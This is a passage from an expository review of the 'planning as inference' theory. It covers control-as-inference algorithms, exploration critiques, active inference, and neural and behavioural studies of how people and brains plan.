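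Another test let the agent control how much it would need to react to events, but penalised it for reducing that need. An agent using value belief propagation left the need at its maximum and earned a reward of 1. An agent using a method based on marginal MAP inference earned 0.33. It could replan after every step, but its calculations assumed a fixed list of actions, so it accepted the penalty to reduce the need to react.

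Under this classification, Toussaint and Storkey's method is exact, but Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues think "planning as learning" is a better name for it, because inference normally leaves a model's settings unchanged. The same name would fit the algorithm in the 2012 article. "Learning" here means fitting a model, which the planner can do without new experience of the world.

Wu and Khardon raise a related question about the direction of the calculation. A planner can assume reward and reason back to the actions, or it can calculate how probable each plan makes the reward and improve the plan directly. Both approaches find the same best plan if the calculations are exact and there is no initial bias. On six types of problem from a 2011 planning competition, the direct approach did better when both used belief propagation, a message-passing method, but there was no significant difference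 with a cruder approximation. People can hardly calculate exactly either, so the equivalence under exact calculation does not show that reasoning back from reward would work as well for them as the direct approach.

### Planning in an unfamiliar world

All these methods assume that the planner knows the probabilities in its model. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without them, so it must sometimes try an action just to learn what happens. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) objected that control as inference does not account for this need, although it is described in terms of posteriors and optimal actions.

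They illustrate the problem with a choice among many actions. The first pays 1. The second pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. All the others pay slightly less than 1. An agent that will choose many times should try the second action at once, since one try reveals which amount it pays. But its expected payoff is 0, so at a temperature of 1, control as inference gives it a weight of exp(0) = 1, against about 2.7 for each of the others. With 100 actions, the agent would try it about once in 270 choices.

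O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a small change, which they call K-learning. It takes the exponential before averaging over what the agent does not know. The second action then has the highest weight, 0.5 × exp(2) + 0.5 × exp(−2) = 3.76. The same mathematical effect made the planner prefer the gamble. It was a fault there because the gamble's odds stay the same however often one plays, but it is useful here because one try removes the uncertainty for good.

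Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, extended the argument to sequences of decisions. In their example, an agent can walk along a chain of states, with a small penalty per step, or leave at any point. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1, and the agent doesn't know which. Under control as inference, the agent in effect tosses a coin at every state to decide whether to continue, so the expected number of attempts before it reaches the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With their method, VAPOR, the agent reaches the end on the first attempt. VAPOR estimates the probability that the best policy passes through each state and takes each action there.

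The objection matters when the proposal has to cover an animal in a new place, but it does not apply to planning with a known model, which is what the 2012 article mainly describes. One figure in the article shows a planner that keeps a memory of its observations because it cannot see the true state directly. If that memory also included the planner's uncertainty about how the world works, ideal planning would value information correctly. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that this ideal calculation is infeasible in all but the simplest problems, and they grant that control as inference has produced algorithms that perform very well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

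### Where active inference differs

Karl Friston's active inference framework also chooses actions by inference, and *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classifies it as a form of control as inference. Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) formally compare the two frameworks in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* and find that they differ mainly in where they store preferences.

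Control as inference leaves preferences out of its model of the world and adds a separate variable for success. A hungry rat, for example, would model the true chance of finding food and then condition on success. Active inference instead builds the preference into the model's predictions, so the rat expects to find food and acts to make that happen. The 2012 proposal belongs with control as inference in this respect, because its reward event depends on the state but is separate from the model of how states follow one another.

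Where a framework puts the agent's preferences affects how the agent explores. In Millidge and colleagues' derivation, active inference has a term for expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. With this term, a rat that doesn't know which arm of a maze holds food would take a detour to look at a sign showing the right arm. Control as inference has no such term and explores only by acting at random. When Millidge and colleagues moved the preferences in active inference to where control as inference puts them, the term disappeared, and the two frameworks became identical for problems with fully visible states.

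Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the standard form of active inference does not answer the objection about exploration. Both frameworks can keep losing reward at a steady rate, however long they learn, when they choose actions at random in proportion to exponential weights. Making active inference always take its top-scoring action does not fix this. The information gained from another try falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of tries so far, while the error in the agent's estimate can fall only as 1/√N. After 100 tries, the information gain has shrunk a hundredfold but the error only tenfold, so the agent can stop choosing the best action while still underestimating it.

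Taking the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes this. If the rewards stay the same, the corrected agent has no better guarantee than one that favours actions it has tried less often. Kandemir and Çelikok find that the corrected agent has an advantage over one leading rival when the goals change in response to what the agent has seen and done. That rival explores only where it matters for the current goal, but information about the world remains useful when the goal changes.

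## Do people and brains plan this way?

### Matching the model to the brain

Solway and Botvinick assign each kind of variable in their generative model to a group of brain areas. They place policies mainly in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, where neurons respond to rules that link situations to responses. They assign predicted states to a wider network that includes the dorsomedial striatum and the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum makes rats less sensitive to outcome devaluation. They assign reward to the basolateral amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes.

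Solway and Botvinick acknowledge that much of this restates existing views about each area. They add an account of how the areas work together, based on the experiment with moving dots. In that experiment, neurons in one area of the monkey brain signal the motion at each moment, and neurons in another add up these signals. In planning, the orbitofrontal cortex would supply a steady signal of how good each outcome is, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex would add up the evidence for each policy.

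To compare the model with recorded neurons, they turned it into a network of neuron-like units. Each unit's firing rate stands for one number in the messages that the planner passes forwards and backwards. Some of the units behaved much like real neurons:

- Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey then chose, and others tracked the value of the chosen juice. The network has units of both kinds.
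- Brian Lau and Paul Glimcher (2008) found neurons in the monkey striatum that fired for a particular eye movement, and whose firing varied with the reward expected for it. One of the network's units also tracked the value of one action and ignored the value of the other.
- Hajime Mushiake and colleagues (2006) had monkeys plan three moves through a maze. Prefrontal neurons for the first, second and third moves became active at about the same time, and the model also settled the three moves largely in parallel.

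This is weak evidence for planning as inference. The recordings already existed when Solway and Botvinick built the network, and they say they designed it to have separate units for each step. A planner that used tree search would also need to represent the values of outcomes and actions, so it could contain similar units. The network also requires neurons to multiply the signals they receive, and requires their dendrites, the branches that receive those signals, to approximate a logarithm. Solway and Botvinick call these two operations particularly speculative.

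Some neural recordings fit the model less well. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) found that activity in the rat hippocampus represented possible future positions one after another, whereas the model would activate them together. Other researchers found neurons in the striatum that respond to particular combinations of action and outcome, and the model has no counterpart to these neurons.

The network leads to two new predictions. The orbitofrontal cortex or amygdala should carry a separate reward signal for each step of a plan. Disrupting the value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex should also disrupt the coding of action values in the striatum or parietal cortex. The second prediction is more informative because it concerns how one area depends on another.

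### Do people weigh up whole plans at once?

Solway and Botvinick studied human behaviour in their 2015 paper *Evidence integration in model-based tree search*. People moved through a small decision tree in two steps, gaining or losing points at each. The researchers compared 13 evidence-integration models that differed in their assumptions about noise, whether people ignore some branches, and the order in which they search.

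*Joint Modeling of Choices and Response Times in Multi-stage Decisions* (Li, 2026) describes the winning model and one of its rivals. Suppose going left earns 2 points and then offers a choice between 1 and −3, while going right earns 1 point and then offers 3 or −1. The rival, a "forward greedy" model, considers only the next reward, so it compares 2 with 1 and tends to go left. The winning model adds up evidence for all four complete paths in parallel. Their totals are 3, −1, 4 and 0, so it tends to go right. It makes its first move when the best path is far enough ahead of the second best, then continues to compare the two remaining paths. People's second choices also took longer when the two remaining rewards were close, so they had not settled the whole plan before the first move.

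This result supports one part of the 2012 theory, that people plan by adding up evidence in parallel. It provides little evidence about whether planning starts by assuming reward, because the winning model adds up rewards directly, and a tree search that evaluated all four paths at once could do the same.

Even the support for parallel planning now looks less secure. Li ran a similar task with 45 people and arranged the states in a circle, so that participants could not use distance on the screen to judge which states were connected. Li then fitted the 13 models in two ways. The parallel model again had the best score with the 2015 method, which fits the group's average accuracy and response times. It scored −289, against −258 for the forward greedy model (lower is better). Li's new method fits each person's choices together with the full spread of their response times, and there the forward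 greedy model had the best score, with 3,523 against 3,557 for the parallel model.

The parallel model fails because it often makes the second choice too early. By the time it makes the first move, it may already have enough evidence for the second. With the settings that best fit the averages, it made the second choice almost instantly on 58% of trials. This helped it match people's average times, but it also predicted a sharp peak of very fast responses that people did not show. Li's method fits individuals as well as full distributions, so either change could explain its result, but a third method also favoured the forward greedy model.

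Neither model fully reproduced the response times, and Li does not conclude that people look only one step ahead. Eye-tracking suggests something between the two models. People looked longer at the first-step rewards while making the first choice, and longer at the second-step rewards afterwards. They also looked longer at the more valuable paths, which a model that gives every path equal attention leaves out.

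Maze experiments provide separate evidence that people consider near and distant parts of a plan together. In *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making*, Li and McClelland (2022) asked people to find the shortest route around two walls, one near the start and one near the goal. The best first move depended on both walls. In the first experiment, which had data from 95 people, both walls affected the first move, though the nearer one tended to have more influence. In the second, the same maze became the first part of a larger one. The final goal was irrelevant to the first move but still influenced people's choices, though the more accurate participants gave it much less weight. Li and McClelland explain these results by a process that weighs all the considerations in parallel. This process does not involve assuming that the goal has been reached and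 reasoning back from it.

### The test of mean–max conflict

The 2012 model predicts that when one side has the better average and the other has the best single outcome (a mean–max conflict), people should lean towards the better average first, then turn to the side with the best outcome. The 2015 study could hardly test this, because fewer than 3% of its trials had such a conflict.

Buc Calderon, Dewulf and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous track paths reveal additive evidence integration in multistep decision making*, designed a task around it. People saw two numbers on each side of a screen. They chose a side, then one of its two numbers, trying to earn as much as possible. In a typical conflict trial, the left offered 3 and 9 and the right offered 7 and 8. The left had the highest number, but the right had the better average, 7.5 against 6. A no-conflict trial might put 7 and 9 on the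 left and 3 and 8 on the right, making the left better on both counts. Each of the three blocks had 96 trials of each type, plus seven with numbers above 9 to stop people from simply looking for a 9.

With 3 and 9 on the left and 7 and 8 on the right, the simplified Solway–Botvinick model without noise starts with a 0.50 probability of going left. This probability falls to 0.42 by the seventh pass and returns to 0.50 only after about 17 passes.

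Buc Calderon and colleagues compared four models. In each, evidence builds up for the four numbers and then drives a movement to the left or right:

- The serial stage model finds the best number first and only then starts to move.
- Hierarchical evidence integration starts to move sooner, but only the leading number on each side influences the movement.
- The hierarchical leaky competing accumulator lets both numbers on a side influence the movement from the start, while they suppress each other.
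- Probabilistic evidence integration is a version of the Solway–Botvinick model. It weights each number by the current probability of choosing it.

In the first experiment, 15 people answered by pressing buttons. They were slower and less accurate on conflict trials, and the difference in accuracy was largest among the fastest responses. But accuracy did not fall below chance as predicted, staying well above 50% even in the fastest fifth. This was a weak test of this prediction, because people had up to 1.5 seconds to respond, and a tighter deadline might have made them answer earlier in their deliberation.

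The second experiment tracked decisions as they developed. Twenty people moved a pen across a tablet towards a target on the left or right. They had to start moving before the numbers appeared, so the pen's path could show which way they were leaning. Buc Calderon and colleagues analysed only the movements that ended on the correct side and divided each into 101 equal time steps. On conflict trials, the average path bent towards the side with the better average and differed reliably from its starting direction between steps 43 and 63. It then turned towards the highest number. On no-conflict trials, the path headed towards the correct side throughout.

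The early bend counts against the serial stage model and hierarchical evidence integration, since neither predicts it. Buc Calderon and colleagues also considered whether people might look at the numbers one at a time in random order, but adding this to hierarchical evidence integration did not produce the bend, even with settings chosen to favour it.

The competing accumulator predicts the bend as well as the probabilistic model does, without any assumption of reward. The two models predict slightly different movements later on, but Buc Calderon and colleagues left it to further work to distinguish between them. They also stress that they use the probabilistic model to express a hypothesis, and do not claim that people make ideal decisions.

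A planner can produce the bend without updating the two steps separately. Suppose it gives each of the four numbers its own probability, repeats the Solway–Botvinick calculation, and moves towards the side with the larger total. The probability of going left still falls, to 0.46 on the third pass, then rises above 0.50 on the eighth. The result therefore shows that both numbers on a side affect the early movement, but many kinds of planner could produce that effect.

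The task may also have made averaging unusually easy. All four numbers were on the screen, with each pair side by side, and people did not have to predict what their first choice would lead to. Buc Calderon and colleagues note that people can quickly judge the average of a set of numbers, much as they can judge the average size of a set of objects. People might have started moving the pen based on a quick visual impression of each pair, before doing any planning.

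### Optimism and sampling

Optimism about outcomes would be better evidence, because it follows from assuming reward. Solway and Botvinick cite work by Wouter Kool, Sarah Getz and Botvinick as some evidence that the brain holds both optimistic and accurate estimates, as their network does. In the version published in 2013, *Neural Representation of Reward Probability*, people thought they were more likely to win gambles they had chosen than identical gambles someone else had imposed on them. In a brain-imaging experiment with the same task, reward-prediction errors did not show this bias.

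The combination of higher estimates and an unbiased brain signal fits the network, but other explanations could also account for it. The usual explanation of the illusion of control also predicts the higher estimates. The unbiased brain signal could come from the habit system, which learns from experience and doesn't need to assume reward.

Botvinick and Toussaint also suggested that people might cope with limited mental capacity by sampling. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), by Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar, describes an artificial agent that can pause during a maze task to imagine a sequence of actions sampled from its own policy. The agent learns when pausing is worth the time. Variations in its pauses resemble variations in how long people think, and its imagined routes resemble patterns of activity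 in the rat hippocampus. But the agent imagines forwards from its current position and does not condition on reward, so it is closer to tree search than to planning as inference.

An experiment with a different task suggests that people do not always combine the evidence they gather. In *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies*, people looked for a target in a branching tree and could check the same fork twice for noisy clues. The second look alone explained their subsequent choice better than both looks together, although the difference was small at the first fork. If people treat their own changing estimates of value in the same way, they would not benefit from repeated passes in the way the Solway–Botvinick model assumes. However, the experiment used visual clues and did not test repeated judgements of value.

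### How cognitive science received the proposal

Active inference is the most direct continuation of the idea. In *Planning and navigation as active inference* (2018), Raphael Kaplan and Karl Friston simulated an agent that explores a maze and then finds its way to a target, choosing its route by inference. They also simulated the brain responses such an agent might produce. The simulations show that inference can produce this kind of navigation, but they do not test the theory against other accounts of how animals navigate.

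In 2012, Solway and Botvinick expressed a reservation about this framework. It does not represent reward separately, which they thought fitted poorly with the orbitofrontal neurons that appear to represent value explicitly.

Most other researchers continued to describe planning as a search through possible futures. In their 2013 review of the field, Dolan and Dayan treated how the brain does model-based calculation as an open question, but they mainly discussed building and searching a tree. They stressed how much this demands of working memory. In *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation* (2014), Nathaniel Daw and Peter Dayan considered how a planner could reduce the work by using cached values, estimates of future reward that the habit system has already learned.

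Experiments support both parts of this approach. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, by Quentin Huys and colleagues, tested people on sequences of moves that gained or lost money. In 77% of choices, people took the action that was valued more highly by a model that searched the whole tree of moves. A model that did not search past large losses explained their choices better. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum*, Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found that people under time pressure look fewer steps ahead and use cached values for the later steps.

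Tree search explains these findings more directly than planning as inference does, because a search can stop early or skip a branch. The Solway–Botvinick model updates every branch on every pass, so it would need an extra rule for what to leave out. Planning as inference could still account for the findings, for example by conditioning on the cached value of a state a few steps away.

Brain imaging does not settle whether people plan by tree search or by inference. *Model-based choices involve prospective neural activity* (2015) used paths that contained different categories of object, which the researchers could identify from brain activity. In people who planned more, brain activity at the time of choice showed stronger signs of the objects ahead. Both tree search and planning as inference predict this, because both represent the states that each action leads to.

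People reason backwards from a goal in some puzzles. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* studied Rush Hour, in which players slide vehicles around a crowded car park so that one car can leave. A player may work out that a lorry blocks the exit, that a car blocks the lorry, and so on. A model of this reasoning predicted people's moves better than a model in which they move at random until they are close enough to the goal to see the solution. Rush Hour has a definite goal and each move has a certain result, so a player can work backwards without calculating probabilities.

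*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* presents the recent model most similar to the Solway–Botvinick network. In this model, different groups of prefrontal neurons represent different moments in the future, and the connections between them reflect which states can follow which. Activity spreads through the network until it settles on a desirable sequence. Like the 2012 model, it treats planning as inference over all the steps of a plan in parallel. Artificial networks that learned to solve planning tasks developed a similar organisation without instructions to do so. This makes it more plausible that learning could produce such a design, but it is not yet known whether the prefrontal cortex plans this way.

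### Botvinick's work after 2012

Botvinick returned to hierarchy in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), in which he, Solway and colleagues asked how best to divide a set of tasks into reusable routines. They treated the best solutions to the tasks as data, then looked for the hierarchy that made them most probable. Four experiments suggested that people discover such hierarchies on their own. The method resembles planning as inference because the researchers assumed good behaviour and worked back to what would explain it. It explains how people organise their actions but not how they choose one at a given moment.

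In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) consider how planning and hierarchy fit together. They describe goal-directed choice as evaluating possible outcomes in advance, a description that applies to tree search as well as inference.

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017), Kimberly Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that the hippocampus stores a successor representation. For each state s, this records how often the animal can expect to visit every other state s′, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

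V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of discounted visits to s′ and R(s′) is the reward there. If a food loses its value, the animal can change R and calculate new values at once, without searching a tree.

The entries in M are the forward messages of Toussaint and Storkey's algorithm, summed over time with discounting. The successor representation has no backward messages and does not assume reward. It also depends on the policy the animal followed while learning M. In the maze with two forks, a hungry rat that had always turned at random would prefer the side with the better average until it changed its behaviour and learned a new M. The Solway–Botvinick model corrects the same mistake through further inference.

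In 2018 Botvinick, by then at DeepMind, moved further from explicit inference in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, written with Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and other colleagues. They trained a recurrent neural network on many related tasks, using reward-prediction errors like those that dopamine neurons appear to signal. They then held its connections fixed and gave it new tasks. The network could still learn, because its ongoing activity kept track of recent actions and rewards. On a two-step task that psychologists use to separate planning from habit, it behaved like a planner, even though it was trained with the kind of method Botvinick and Toussaint had associated with habits. The researchers had not given it a generative model or made it assume a reward. It might have learned something equivalent to inference, but their theory does not require that.
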